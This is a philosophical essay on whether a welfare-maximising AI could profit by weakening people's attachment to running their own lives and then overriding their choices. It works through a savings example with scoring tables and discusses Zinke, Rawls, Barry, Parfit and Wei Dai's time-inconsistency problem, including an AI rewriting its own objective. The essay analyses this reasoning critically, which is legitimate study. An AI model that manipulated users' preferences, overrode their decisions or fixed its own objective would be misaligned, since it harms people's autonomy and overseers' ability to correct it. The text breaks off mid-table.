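# Changing what people want so that overriding their choices no longer counts as a loss

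## How changing what people want can remove the cost of overriding them

A welfare maximiser is an agent that picks whichever action leads to the greatest total human welfare, as its objective defines welfare. The idea comes from utilitarianism, a moral theory that requires only that we bring about as much total well-being as possible, counting everyone. The most similar proposal in AI research is by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he recommends building machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. These machines begin unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from how people behave. One problem he lists as open is how to make sure that such a machine has no incentive to change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

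That problem is especially acute when the preference is the wish to run one's own life. Most people mind when somebody else decides for them, so an AI that aims at their welfare has a reason to leave their choices alone, but only as long as they mind. An AI that could weaken the wish might do so first and then take over their decisions, with very little loss to anyone as measured by its objective.

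### Welfare and preference satisfaction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into the usual three families. Hedonists identify a good life with pleasure and the absence of pain, desire theorists with getting what one wants, and objective list theorists with a set of goods, such as knowledge or friendship, that need not reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire. The argument fits most naturally with desire theories, which have dominated economics because economists can observe choices far more easily than they can measure pleasure.

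The plainest version, in Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), is that getting what we want is good for us in itself, and wanting something that does not come about is bad for us. Most desire theorists add that the stronger the desire, the more its satisfaction benefits us and the more its frustration harms us. We can then value a whole life by adding up its satisfactions and subtracting its frustrations. This way of thinking is often called *preferentist*, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) uses the term critically for AI research that treats human preferences as the foundation for what a system should do.

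Preference satisfaction, in this sense, is a match between what a person wants and what is the case, not a feeling. On Zinke's definition in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, it depends only on whether the content of the preference comes true. Someone who wants her brother to recover from an illness gets what she wants when he recovers, even if she never finds out.

### Why a maximiser might leave people alone

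Overriding people means deciding a matter for them against the choice they make or would make. In the forum post *Is friendly AI trivial if the AI cannot rewire human values*, a LessWrong user called Alerus gave a reason to think a well-built maximiser would seldom do this. Alerus imagined an AI that maximises subjective well-being and argued that it probably would not wire everybody into virtual reality machines, because nearly everyone would hate to lose their autonomy by force and the plan would therefore lower well-being. On this account, the AI needs no separate rule about freedom, because people's dislike of being overridden is already counted in the total.

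Attachment to control is how much a person minds not making the decisions about her own life, and economists have estimated the monetary value of something close to it. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) had pairs of subjects play a game in which one player, the principal, held the right to choose a project and the effort to put into it. More effort cost more but made success more likely. The principal set the minimum effort she would require from the other player, the agent, to hand over this right, and otherwise kept it. At that minimum, running the project herself and letting the agent run it should be equally attractive to her.

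Each of those two options is a gamble for money. Later in the session, the experimenters presented both gambles again as lotteries, without mentioning who had been in charge, and asked the principal what guaranteed sum she would accept instead of each one. If principals valued control only as a means to money, the two sums would be equal. On average, principals valued the agent's gamble 16.7 per cent more than the one they had controlled themselves, which means they had been giving up money to stay in charge.

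Most subjects did this, and the premium rose with the stakes and as the agent's interests came closer to the principal's. The second result counts against the expectation that people will stop minding once the decider shares their interests. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports the same attachment to decision rights among French and Japanese subjects, and traces it to a desire for self-reliance. Desires for power and for independence from others made no significant difference.

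These were laboratory choices about money, and the alternative decider was another person. For AI, there is survey evidence. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI before about 45 possible uses of AI agents. Respondents were more willing to hand over travel and communication than health or professional matters. In free-text answers, they often accepted an agent doing most of a task so long as a human kept oversight or the final say, which overriding takes away.

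### The argument

Alerus's reassurance depends on an assumption the post states openly, that the AI cannot alter what people value by any means beyond those humans have today. If the AI could reshape people in new ways, the reassurance would no longer hold. Reshaping means acting so that people come to have different preferences or values, by any means from argument to direct alteration of the brain.

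1. A person's welfare depends on how far the world matches her preferences, and the preferences that count are the ones she has at the time.
2. What she loses when an AI overrides her depends on her attachment to control. The less she minds, the smaller the loss.
3. An AI can weaken that attachment, at some cost.
4. The objective counts the match between what she wants and what is the case. A match that comes from changing her wants counts for as much as one that comes from changing the world.
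5. So reshaping her and then overriding her can score higher than respecting her choice, and higher than overriding her as she is.

Premise 4 follows directly from the plain desire theory. In Zinke's example, Ann is holding a banana but would rather have an apple. One can fetch her an apple or get her to prefer the banana, and an instruction to maximise preference satisfaction gives no reason to choose the first. Zinke quotes John Rawls, who says that if satisfaction is all that matters, we must be ready "even to abandon attachments and loyalties" whenever we expect that to bring more of it.

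The second method isn't always sinister, either. Zinke describes a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice. Singing lessons won't help, and a parent who encourages her interest in painting seems to do her a kindness. A flat ban on changing preferences would forbid that too. At the other extreme, Zinke describes a preference adjustment machine, which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and installs strong new ones for whatever is already the case. Plugging everyone in would maximize satisfaction without improving anything in the outside world. Many people, including Zinke, recoil from this. The argument about control requires only that one preference get weaker, which is a much smaller change than the machine makes.

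An AI may be able to weaken this preference, since preferences in general do change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) collects work that explains changes in behaviour by habit, imitation and parental influence, and notes that adults no longer want what they wanted as children. Other people can also change preferences deliberately. Franklin (2022) cites an experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg in which people recorded their views, the experimenters secretly altered the record, and many of the participants then shifted their views to fit the falsified answers. A commenter on Alerus's post argued that the diamond trade would hardly exist if De Beers had not persuaded people to want diamonds. Preferences can also be changed unintentionally. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a recommender system that optimises for immediate enjoyment and,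 as a by-product, leaves its users with less appetite for anything long.

The evidence about attachment to control is thinner. *DoubleAgents* (2025) studied people who used an AI agent to organise events by email. Their comfort with letting the system draft messages rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8 on a seven-point scale. In a survey, Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated. Neither result shows that anyone cared less about running their own life. The email users may simply have learned that the system writes decent emails, and the causation in the survey could go either way, since people who like handing tasks over would also have tried AI sooner. These studies support the modest claim that people's willingness to hand over control can change. Premise 3 needs a stronger claim about what a capable system could do if it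 set out to change people, and so far that claim rests only on extrapolation.

### A worked example

Suppose a woman saves little for her old age. She knows the figures, and no further information would change her mind. She also badly wants a comfortable retirement, and counting all her preferences over her life, saving at a higher rate would be better for her by *g* = 10 units. She would still pick the lower rate on her own, and she very much minds having anyone else set it. If the AI sets it anyway, she loses *c* = 15 units.

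If the AI cannot reshape her, its best option is to respect her choice, which scores 0, because overriding her scores 10 − 15 = −5. Now suppose it can reshape her, and over some months of conversation it brings her to see control over her money as a chore. The reshaping lowers the score by *k* = 1, which includes any welfare lost in the process, and reduces her loss from being overridden to *c′* = 2. Her taste for spending has not changed, so she would still pick the lower rate and the AI still overrides her, but she no longer cares much who decides.

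| What the AI does | Score if *g* = 10 | Score if *g* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Respects her choice | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides her as she is | 10 − 15 = −5 | 20 − 15 = 5 |
| Reshapes her, then respects her choice | −1 | −1 |
| Reshapes her, then overrides her | 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 | 20 − 2 − 1 = 17 |

In general, reshaping followed by overriding beats respecting her choice when

*g* − *c′* − *k* > 0.

This condition does not include *c*, her original attachment. The plan would score 7 whether *c* was 15 or 1,500, unless a stronger attachment is also harder to shift. So the protection Alerus counted on, which was supposed to grow with how much people mind, does not grow against an AI that can change how much they mind.

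In the right-hand column, where *g* = 20, the AI would override her even without reshaping, for a score of 5, but it scores 17 if it reshapes her first. Reshaping beats plain overriding whenever it lowers her loss by more than *k*, the amount reshaping itself subtracts from the score, that is, when *k* < *c* − *c′*. The AI can therefore gain from reshaping her even when it would have overridden her anyway, as well as when her resistance would otherwise have protected her decision.

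Looking at a single decision understates the AI's incentive, because the loss from reshaping, *k*, counts only once, whereas a weaker attachment to control lowers the loss in every later decision. If the amounts simply add up, *n* decisions of the same kind score *n*(*g* − *c′*) − *k*. If *k* is raised to 30, the plan fails for one decision, scoring 10 − 2 − 30 = −22, but over ten decisions it scores 80 − 30 = 50. The AI therefore gains more by weakening attachment to control than by changing any particular want. Making Ann like bananas adds one banana's worth of satisfaction, but if she stops minding who decides, overriding her about anything causes little loss.

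The comparison between 15 and 2 is a weak point in the arithmetic because it puts the woman's feelings before and after the change on one scale, and somebody has to choose that scale. The Alignment Forum post *Optimisation in manipulating humans* makes the related point that many ways of formalising "satisfy human preferences" agree as long as the AI cannot influence what people value. Once it can, they give different results, because stretching or shrinking the scale for one set of values changes which human values would best serve the AI's objective. The figure of 7 therefore depends partly on how the designers chose to compare a strong preference with the weak one that replaces it.

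### Cases that look similar

Suppose instead that the AI deceives the woman by secretly raising her saving rate and showing her a false statement. She still wants to set the rate herself and doesn't, so the mismatch is as large as before and *c* stays at 15. Under premise 1, the AI gains nothing by hiding what it has done. (Heathwood discusses a variant of the desire theory that counts only what enters a person's awareness, and on that variant the false statement would lower *c*.) In practice, though, deceiving people and changing what they want can be hard to separate. Participants in the experiment that Franklin cites were first misled about what they had said and ended up holding new views.

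Correcting a mistake also differs from the reshaping in premise 3, which changes what a person cares about for its own sake. A person may prefer fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and drop the preference when she stops believing it, though she still wants healthy teeth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between preference changes that come from changed beliefs and changes in a person's basic evaluations. In Richard Jeffrey's 1977 model of belief-driven change, the value she places on each complete way the world might be stays fixed, and only the probabilities shift. If the woman in the earlier example had resisted because she thought the AI was bad at sums, seeing its record could have lowered her resistance without changing how much she valued control. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that nearly every apparent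 change of taste, including fashion and addiction, comes down to changes in information, prices and income. If they were right, premise 3 would rarely apply. But models in which only beliefs change are fairly tightly constrained, and it is doubtful that they can account for every change in preference.

A third related idea is to replace people rather than change what they want. A forum user asked in 2007 whether it would be easier to change preferences than to change the universe, and Wei Dai's post *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* (2010) added that a superintelligent AI might kill everybody and create new people who are easier to satisfy. That raises the question of whether a gain to someone who would not otherwise exist can make up for a loss to someone who does. Zinke sets this question aside by considering only beings who already exist. The worked example does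 the same, since the loss and the gain are both to one woman who exists throughout.

### If welfare is something other than getting what one wants

The argument is easier to make on a hedonist view. The loss *c* is then the distress that being overridden causes, and changing what she wants reduces it, as would the false statement or a pill. The familiar objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people any experiences they like but keeps them from living their actual lives. A hedonist who accepts the machine has no obvious reason to refuse the milder treatment.

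If a list of goods includes self-direction, *c′* cannot fall below the value the list assigns to it, however little the woman comes to care about deciding for herself. If that value is 9 or more, the plan in the example no longer produces a net gain. Some theorists hold a hybrid view on which an item benefits a person only if she also wants or enjoys it. On that view, reshaping could remove this minimum as well.

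### Where the premises are open to attack

People who want to go on valuing their independence have a higher-order preference, a preference about their own preferences. One objection to premise 3 is that changing what they value would frustrate this preference, so the change itself would count as a loss. Philosophers who would judge the outcome by the woman's earlier wants reject the words "at the time" in premise 1. Premise 2 fails if control is worth having even for someone who has stopped wanting it. Writers on adaptive preferences, which people form because only one option is available, dispute premise 4 because where a want came from may affect how much its satisfaction is worth. A critic of manipulation can accept premise 4 as a true description of a bad objective, granting that the plan scores 7 but denying that the score settles how one may treat a person. Engineers can try to build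 systems for which premise 4 is false by writing objectives that give no credit for changing a want. Others expect AI to influence people whatever its designers do, and would restrict premise 3 so that helpful changes remain possible but the AI does not choose them.

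## Whether a wish not to be changed can block the change

Most people care which values they have. Voorhoeve argues in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that this is part of being committed to anything. Someone devoted to ending world poverty also wants to go on wanting it to end. Someone who loves her partner will take steps to keep the affection alive. A person who didn't care what her values were would lack most of the causes and relationships that fill other people's lives.

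The woman who saves too little would probably object to the AI's plan. She wants to set her own saving rate, and she also wants to keep caring about setting it. The second wish is a higher-order preference, and reshaping her goes against it. An objective that counts all her preferences should count this one too, so *k*, the amount that reshaping subtracts from the score, should be larger than the 1 unit assumed so far. The plan fails if *k* is large enough.

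A wish not to be changed might not block the change, because an AI that can change preferences may be able to change this higher-order preference too.

### Zinke's case for changing preferences

Zinke discusses this objection while defending preference change as a way of doing good. She rejects the view that only changing the facts to fit people's preferences has value. She also rejects the opposite extreme, on which one should persuade a starving man to welcome death even when one could feed him. Her own position, liberal preference utilitarianism, is that an act is good if it maximises total satisfaction, whether by changing the facts or the preferences. This is premise 4 of the argument about control, stated as a moral theory.

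Zinke supports it with two cases. One is the would-be pop star who cannot sing, whom she calls Ann. In the other, Ann has grown up and is planning her honeymoon with Ben. He wants the sea and she wants the mountains, but they can afford only one trip and are determined to take it together. No holiday would satisfy them both as they are, so a friend who wants them both satisfied has to change what at least one of them wants. Zinke thinks the point holds even if we count only ideal preferences, those a person would have after calm and fully informed reflection.

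In both cases someone would be disappointed unless a preference changed. The woman's attachment to control is different, because the AI could satisfy it by leaving her alone.

### Changing the highest preference first

Zinke explains the higher-order objection by sorting preferences into levels. First-order preferences are about the world, such as wanting an apple. Second-order preferences are about first-order ones, and a preference of order *n* + 1 concerns only preferences of order *n* or below. Suppose Ann wants to be a pop star and also wants nobody to interfere with that ambition. Steering her towards painting then frustrates her second-order preference, so total preference satisfaction may fall.

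Her answer is to remove the wish for non-interference first and then change the ambition. If a third-order wish protects the second-order one, the third-order wish is removed before either. If the levels go on for ever, all the relevant preferences are changed at the same moment. This way, no one ever frustrates a higher-order preference that Ann still has.

The economist Frank Hahn had seen the difficulty decades earlier, in his contribution to Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). An economist who wants to judge a policy that alters tastes might ask people which tastes they would rather have. But Hahn saw no reason to think the answers would stay fixed. In one society people might prefer a soldier's tastes to a scholar's, and in another the reverse, so a policy that changes society can change the standard for judging it. (The philosopher David Enoch makes a related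 point about oppression, which can shape preferences at every level.)

Voorhoeve gives an example that uses a scale from 0, the worst life by a person's own standards, to 1, the best. Paul, a struggling artist, rates his life at 0.8 and the life of a successful banker, with a banker's values, at only 0.3. His values then drift, without coercion or trickery, and he becomes the banker. He now rates the banker's life at 1 and does not regret the change. Under an objective that scores each life by the preferences Paul has while living it, his score rises from 0.8 to 1, even though Paul the artist expected a fall from 0.8 to 0.3.

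In the running example, suppose going against the woman's second-order wish counts as a loss of 12 units. Then *k* is 13 and the plan scores 10 − 2 − 13 = −5, so the wish protects her. But if the AI can first talk her out of the wish at a loss of 3, *k* is 4 and the plan scores 10 − 2 − 4 = 4. Raising the 12 to 1,200 changes nothing, unless a stronger wish is also harder to remove, because the AI can still remove the wish instead of going against it. Her original attachment to control dropped out of the calculation in the same way.

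Zinke grants that this would be very demanding in practice, but sets the point aside because she is asking what would be good rather than what anyone should try to do. The point matters for an AI weighing actual plans, because every extra preference it has to alter adds to *k*.

Timing is also a problem. The woman wished that nobody would *ever* weaken her attachment to control, and if the AI removes that wish and then weakens the attachment, what she wished against has still happened. Macintosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, holds that a preference can be satisfied after its owner has lost it or died, as when an executor carries out a will. Presumably it can also be frustrated then. Macintosh adds that the former owner gets no utility from such satisfaction, and premise 1 counts only the preferences a person has at the time. Zinke's sequence therefore works only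 if past wishes don't count in their own right.

### A wish that covers itself

In a footnote, Zinke raises a worry about her own answer. A person might well want nobody to alter any of their values, including this one, but her hierarchy has no level for a preference that refers to itself. There is no higher preference to change first, and changing everything at once doesn't help, because that changes the wish too.

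Zinke leaves open whether preferences that protect themselves from change make sense. They seem at least as intelligible as a vow never to give up one's faith, which normally includes never giving up the vow. Self-reference does make some wishes nonsensical. For example, a wish that this very wish be frustrated would be satisfied only if it were frustrated. A self-protecting wish avoids this problem because it is satisfied if everyone leaves the person's values alone and frustrated if someone tampers with them.

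If the woman has a wish like this, the AI can no longer avoid the penalty by working in the right order. Zinke replies that the AI could still accept the penalty, since satisfying all her other preferences may outweigh violating this one. In the example, reshaping and then overriding scores 10 − 2 − *k*, so it brings no net gain once *k* reaches 8. One unit of *k* is the original penalty for reshaping, so a self-protecting wish worth 7 units or more is enough to save her decision. Unlike an ordinary second-order wish, this one protects her more the more strongly she holds it.

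| | If *g* = 10 | If *g* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reshaping stops paying for one decision at | *k* = 8 | *k* = 13 |
| Reshaping stops paying for ten decisions at | *k* = 80 | *k* = 130 |
| What the AI does beyond that point | Respects her choices | Overrides her as she is |

Violating the wish, like the rest of *k*, counts only once, no matter how many decisions follow. So a wish strong enough to block the change when only a single choice about savings is at stake may be far too weak to block it when a lifetime of choices is.

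In the right-hand column, a strong wish not to be changed leaves her values intact, but her choice is still overridden. She is also worse off by the objective's own measure, because she minds being overridden as much as before.

One could give the wish infinite weight so that nothing could outweigh it, but Voorhoeve's utility functions have upper and lower limits to avoid the paradoxes that infinite values create. A more practical objection is that a maximiser that gave infinite weight to a person's wish to "let nobody alter any of my values" would have to put shielding her from teachers, friends and novels ahead of everything else it could do for her.

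It is not obvious when to count the loss of the 7 units, because the change removes the wish, so she never holds it at a time when it has already been altered. If the wish is about the future, the loss can be counted on the day before the change, when she still holds the wish and it is already certain to be frustrated. An objective that only checked, at each moment, whether anyone had tampered with her values so far would never record a loss.

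### The adjustment machine and a rule against it

Zinke takes more seriously the objection from her preference adjustment machine, which makes people want whatever is already the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, Ann will come to want that intensely. Higher-order wishes can't block the machine, because it rewrites those as well. And liberal preference utilitarianism makes plugging in a duty, for oneself and for everybody else. (Derek Parfit's addictive drug, which creates a strong daily craving and comes with an ample supply, is a milder relative.)

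*The Desire Machine* describes almost the same device and adds that its users would approve of everything that happens, lose any motive to act, and sink into lethargy. It considers whether the machine could be ruled out because a change of desire is rational only if the new desires fit with the old ones, including desires about one's desires. But an adult's desires hardly cohere with the ones she had at five, and growing up isn't a mistake. At most, this requirement means that one ought not to enter the machine. A life inside it would still contain more satisfied desires and so, on the theory, more well-being.

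Zinke suggests that a preference theory needs an extra rule, a Preference Principle, to separate acceptable changes to preferences from unacceptable ones. Her example of such a rule is to satisfy people's actual preferences first, and to change them only when they can't be satisfied, for instance because they are wildly unrealistic or contradict one another. This rule permits the painting lessons and the persuasion before the honeymoon but forbids the machine.

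It is less clear whether the rule protects the woman with the savings. She wants a comfortable retirement, but she also wants to set a saving rate that will prevent one. These preferences conflict just as Ann's and Ben's do, although one person holds both. The rule would then allow the AI to change something, but it does not specify whether that should be her taste for spending, her hopes for retirement or her attachment to control, so a maximiser would choose whichever change scored best.

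Zinke doubts that a pure preference theory can justify the rule. If satisfaction is the only good, satisfying a preference that someone installed last week is worth as much as satisfying an equally strong one that its owner has had all her life, so there is no reason to serve the older one first. Possible reasons include a person's autonomy, her identity, or her being the author of what she wants, but these have no natural place in the theory. Appealing to people's wish to have their actual preferences served first doesn't help either, since one could change that wish too. *The Desire Machine* also goes beyond preferences. It proposes weighting each satisfied desire by how fitting it is, meaning how far its object deserves to be desired, and accepts that this standard cannot come from what the person happens to want.

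A utilitarian could still defend the rule by its effects. The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* lists some: people who override consent are often wrong about the benefits, and the practice destroys trust. These are good reasons for caution, but they no longer apply when the AI is confident of the gain and nobody will find out.

### Rawls's charge and Barry's reply

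The remark about abandoning "attachments and loyalties" that Zinke quotes from John Rawls comes from "Social Unity and Primary Goods", his essay in the Sen and Williams collection. Its target there is narrower than preference theories in general. Rawls is discussing a form of utilitarianism in which everyone compares whole lives by a single function,

*w* = *u*(*x*, *y*),

where *x* covers a person's circumstances, such as her goods, rights and opportunities, *y* covers the person herself, including her abilities, aims and desires, and *w* is her well-being. Rawls calls *u* a shared highest-order preference function, because all citizens agree on its rankings and revise their own aims to score higher on it. Since *y* is a variable like *x*, altering one's desires is as good a way to raise *w* as improving one's situation. People who lived like this would have no aims that were definitely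 theirs. Rawls calls them "bare persons", and thinks the idea is psychologically intelligible only on a hedonist view, where there is some agreeable feeling for everyone to pursue.

The woman's highest-order preference is to keep her attachments. Rawls describes nearly the reverse, a bare person who would trade any attachment for a higher *w*. Voorhoeve's examples of love and commitment suggest that real people mostly aren't bare persons, but an AI that maximises *w* treats them as if they were. Rawls doesn't claim that this refutes utilitarianism, and says he is only tracing its consequences.

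The political theorist Brian Barry denied that the consequence follows. He argued against Rawls's sentence in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change* (1989) and returned to it in *Rationality and Want-Satisfaction* (2008). There he argues that it is good to satisfy the wants people actually have, but that this doesn't commit anyone to acquiring wants that are easier to satisfy. A football fan wants his team to win. Being a fan means caring how *this* team does, so someone who switched sides in the middle of each match would not be one, and a philosopher who advised a fan to support a better team would have misunderstood him.

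Barry's other example, also in the 1989 discussion, comes from a film. An unsuccessful songwriter makes a pact with the Devil for success, and the Devil puts him in the body of a famous rock star while somebody else takes over his old life. The songwriter complains that this is not what he bargained for, and Barry agrees. The songwriter had wanted his songs to be hits and everything else to stay the same. Barry compares this with killing a person and replacing him with someone more satisfied. If utilitarians can refuse to call that an improvement, they can also refuse to say that a man gains by turning into somebody with quite different tastes.

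The comparison is a stretch for the woman in the example, who becomes less attached to one thing but is otherwise unchanged. Robert Goodin's answer to Barry, *Actual Preferences, Actual People* (1991), has a similar limit. Goodin urges preference utilitarians to care about how people's lives go, not about wants apart from the people who have them. But the woman exists before and after the change, so the AI can say it has improved her life.

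Barry has a stronger point that doesn't depend on her becoming someone else. On his thesis, two states of affairs can be ranked only if people's preferences are the same in both. He accepts that one could add up satisfaction across different preferences, but says that calling the larger total better means adopting a doctrine that he thinks Rawls successfully criticized. On Barry's thesis, then, the AI may compare respecting the woman's choice (0) with overriding her as she is (−5). It may not compare either with the 7 units from the reshaped woman, so the argument for reshaping her can't be made.

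If the two outcomes cannot be ranked, the thesis also gives no reason to avoid reshaping her, to regret the change, or to stop someone else from making it. The forum post on replaceability raises this problem for any appeal to incomparability. It proposes, where Barry is silent, that frustrating the attitudes a person already has should count as a loss that newly created attitudes cannot make up for. Barry expected his thesis to play a supporting part in some richer ethical theory. Without one, an AI that had changed the woman for some unrelated reason could then override her and see nothing wrong in it, since her new wants would by then be the ones she actually had.

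### Revising one's own preferences

Zinke suggests in passing that Ann, by the same reasoning as her parent, should adapt her ambition. Macintosh gives the fullest argument that changing one's own preferences can be rational, but it is quite different from the AI's.

Suppose you want as many marbles as possible and have none. I have plenty and am tired of guarding them, so I offer you five if you will come to want exactly five, since you would then stop trying to steal the rest. Macintosh concludes that you should change, because you would then have five marbles instead of none. He generalises that it is rational to keep your preferences only if no others would do more to bring about what you now prefer. He thinks this is true even when the change will leave you dissatisfied. If I will give you the five marbles only once you hate marbles, he thinks you should come to hate them, because you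 are choosing by the preferences you have now.

The AI's plan fails this test. By the woman's present preferences, being reshaped and then overridden is worth 10 − 15 − 1 = −6, since she would still not be running her own affairs. If the higher saving rate is worth 20, the total rises to 4, but overriding her without changing her would give her 5, so she gains nothing she now wants by losing her attachment. She would have a reason to change only if the AI, like the owner of the marbles, made the better retirement conditional on her ceasing to mind. Macintosh notes that if someone's wish to keep her preferences is at least as strong as her other preferences, changing them is irrational for her. A wish not to be changed can therefore block a person from revising her own preferences even where it cannot block a maximiser from revising them, because she judges the change by what she wants beforehand.

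Who makes the change matters to Macintosh as well. He imagines an evil empire that will attack unless Christ sincerely prefers to retaliate. Macintosh says that if Christ reasons his way to that preference because having it will prevent all the harm, he is still the same person, with aims that have developed out of his old ones, but that he is no longer Christ if someone gives him the same vengeful values by rewiring his brain against his will.

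This doesn't rule out all outside help. Macintosh allows that people may arrange to change themselves with a pill, hypnotherapy or better company, and a woman who asks an AI to help her stop fretting about money does something similar. The months of conversation in the running example are harder to classify. The woman in that example might find every step persuasive and reach the conclusion by her own reasoning, although the AI had picked that conclusion in advance for the score it would produce. She would have taken part in the change, but it would not serve what she wanted when the conversations began.

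## Which preferences count when they change over time

Being reshaped and then overridden is worth −6 to the woman if judged by what she wanted before the conversations began, and 7 if judged by what she wants at each moment. The events of her life are the same in both cases, and the value changes only depending on whether we use her old, strong attachment to control or the weak one that replaced it. Whoever writes the objective has to choose which to use.

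One could also judge everything by the preferences she has at the end. This gives 7 again in the basic example, but the rule is laxer. Suppose she has a self-protecting wish not to be changed, worth 12 units, which disappears when the AI changes her. The AI loses those 12 units on the day before the change if her preferences at each moment count, but not if only her final preferences count, because the wish is gone by then. The order of events also stops mattering, because an AI that overrides her while she still objects can change her mind afterwards.

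| Preferences that count | Basic plan | With a self-protecting wish worth 12 | If the AI overrides her first and reshapes her later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | 7 | −5 | −6 |
| Those she had before the change | −6 | −18 | −6 |
| Those she has at the end | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Respecting her choice scores 0 under all three rules, so only the rule in the middle row protects her in every column. Under that rule the plan scores *g* − *c* − *k*, which is always less than the *g* − *c* from overriding her as she is, so weakening her attachment gains nothing in itself. It might still raise the score if she would otherwise resist the higher saving rate and her resistance would lower the score by more than *k*. Even under this rule, the AI overrides her once *g* is above 15. But the rule does remove the gain from weakening her attachment, which the argument depends on, and this raises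 the question of why anyone would reject it.

### Before what?

One reason is that "before" needs a date. *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem* shows what can go wrong when an AI has to supply one. The post starts from the 2007 forum question of whether it would be easier to change preferences than the universe. Let *w* be a complete history of the world. The first objective is

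*U*(*w*) = the sum of the utilities of *w* according to everyone who exists in *w*.

An AI can raise *U* by persuading people to like things as they are, or by replacing them with people who are easier to please. So Wei Dai tries a second objective:

*U′*(*w*) = the sum of the utilities of *w* according to everyone who exists when the AI decides.

Replacements now add nothing. Persuasion is harder to handle because the definition specifies whose preferences count but not when. The woman exists when the AI decides and afterwards, so if her later preferences count, reshaping her still scores 7. To handle persuasion too, *U′* has to use what those people want when the AI decides, which makes it the "before" rule with "before" meaning the time of the decision.

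The trouble is that now keeps moving. Say the AI foresees that by seventy the woman will have tired of managing money, without any prompting. At that point *U′* will favour taking over, since she will hardly mind. But today she minds a great deal about running her own affairs at seventy, and by today's reckoning that takeover is a loss. If the AI can rewrite its own objective, it can prevent the loss by switching today to

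*U″*(*w*) = the sum of the utilities of *w* according to everyone who existed at *T*₀,

where *T*₀ is the date of the switch. All its later decisions will then serve what it is aiming at now. The AI has become consistent, but only by letting whoever was alive on one arbitrary date shape the whole future. A utilitarian, who thinks everybody's welfare counts, would hardly want that. People born later matter under *U″* only as far as someone alive at *T*₀ cared about them. One commenter on the post found this acceptable, since many living people do care. Another saw that fixing the objective to the people of today leaves no room for growth, even for those people themselves.

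A third commenter thought that only a badly programmed AI would switch from *U′* to *U″*. *U′* is a rule whose output varies with time and *U″* is a different function, a snapshot of that output, so an AI that really followed *U′* would have no reason to replace it. That seems right if the AI scores each future period by what people will want in that period. But such an AI can raise its score by changing what they will want, and the plan is back at 7. An AI that scores the future by today's preferences doesn't gain from that change, but it has a reason to fix the date at which preferences are read.

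Wei Dai wonders whether one could instead count everyone's preferences, including those of the dead and of people who might have existed, an approach he credits to the economist Robin Hanson. It is hard to decide how to weight them. Giving equal weight to every logically possible set of preferences leaves no overall preference, because each set has an exact opposite that cancels it.

### Adding up desires or judging the whole life

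In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Derek Parfit (1984) offers another way to avoid adding up whatever a person wants at each moment. He calls a theory *Summative* if, like the plain desire theory, it adds up satisfactions and subtracts frustrations. He tests such theories with a case in which someone injects a woman with an addictive drug. The drug causes daily cravings that are neither pleasant nor painful, and she can always satisfy them. She would rather not be an addict, but that preference is weaker than all the cravings combined, so a Summative theory implies that the person who injected her benefited her.

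Parfit rejects the proposal to leave out desires that a person would prefer not to have, because it gives the wrong result about pain. Someone in agony badly wants the agony to stop. She would also prefer not to have that desire, since without it her state would not be painful. If the desire doesn't count, being in agony isn't bad for her.

He prefers *Global* theories, which count only preferences about a whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. The addict has already taken her cravings into account when she decides that she would rather not live like this, so a Global theory doesn't count them again. This resolves the drug case, but partly because her preference about being an addict stays the same. She doesn't want to become one before the first injection, and she regrets it afterwards.

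The woman with the savings may have no such regret. Before the change, she wants, on the whole, a life she runs herself. Afterwards, comparing the same two lives, she may well prefer the one with the comfortable retirement. Both preferences are global, so a Global theory needs some further way to decide between them.

Parfit discusses a small case of this kind. He can go to a party or stay at home with *King Lear*, and whichever he picks, he won't regret it. If the absence of regret proved that he had picked the better evening, each evening would be better than the other. He concludes that we must look at what he would prefer in both alternatives and compare the strength of those preferences. If he would be only mildly glad of the party but very glad of *Lear*, *Lear* is better. This comparison could protect the woman if the AI left her merely resigned to having her money managed, but it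 would also give the AI a reason to make her delighted with the arrangement.

It is also unclear how much a person's earlier wishes should count once she has lost them. Parfit is willing to count the desires of the dead. If a man wanted above all to be a good parent, and his mistakes ruin his children's lives after he dies, Parfit thinks a theory based on desires about one's own life should hold that the man's life went worse. Parfit is more troubled by desires that someone has given up. If they count, their weight may depend on how long she had them, and he suspects this is a weakness in the theory.

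Whether the loss counts may depend on what sort of desire was changed. Krister Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, takes from Parfit the idea that some attitudes are conditional on their own persistence. A man may favour being married only on the condition that he would still favour it once he was. If he instead thinks marriage sacred, he favours it even for a future self who no longer does. The woman's desire for control could be of either sort. If she wants to set her own saving rate only for as long as she goes on wanting to, an AI that removes the desire hasn't gone against it, and there is no loss of 15 units even under the "before" rule. If self-reliance is an ideal of hers, the whole loss still counts. We can't tell from the laboratory experiments on decision rights which sort is more common, because they measured what people would give up to stay in charge that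 day.

### Asking whoever leads the life

Bykvist thinks it a mistake to look for one vantage point from which to judge all the lives a person might lead. He begins with two principles that look harmless. One is that a life is good for you if and only if you would favour it while leading it. The other is that if you would prefer life A to life B whichever you led, A is better for you. They can conflict, as they do for someone with these attitudes, where positive numbers mean favouring a life and negative ones disliking it:

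| | Attitude to life A | Attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
| While leading A | 0 | −2 |
| While leading B | 8 | 6 |

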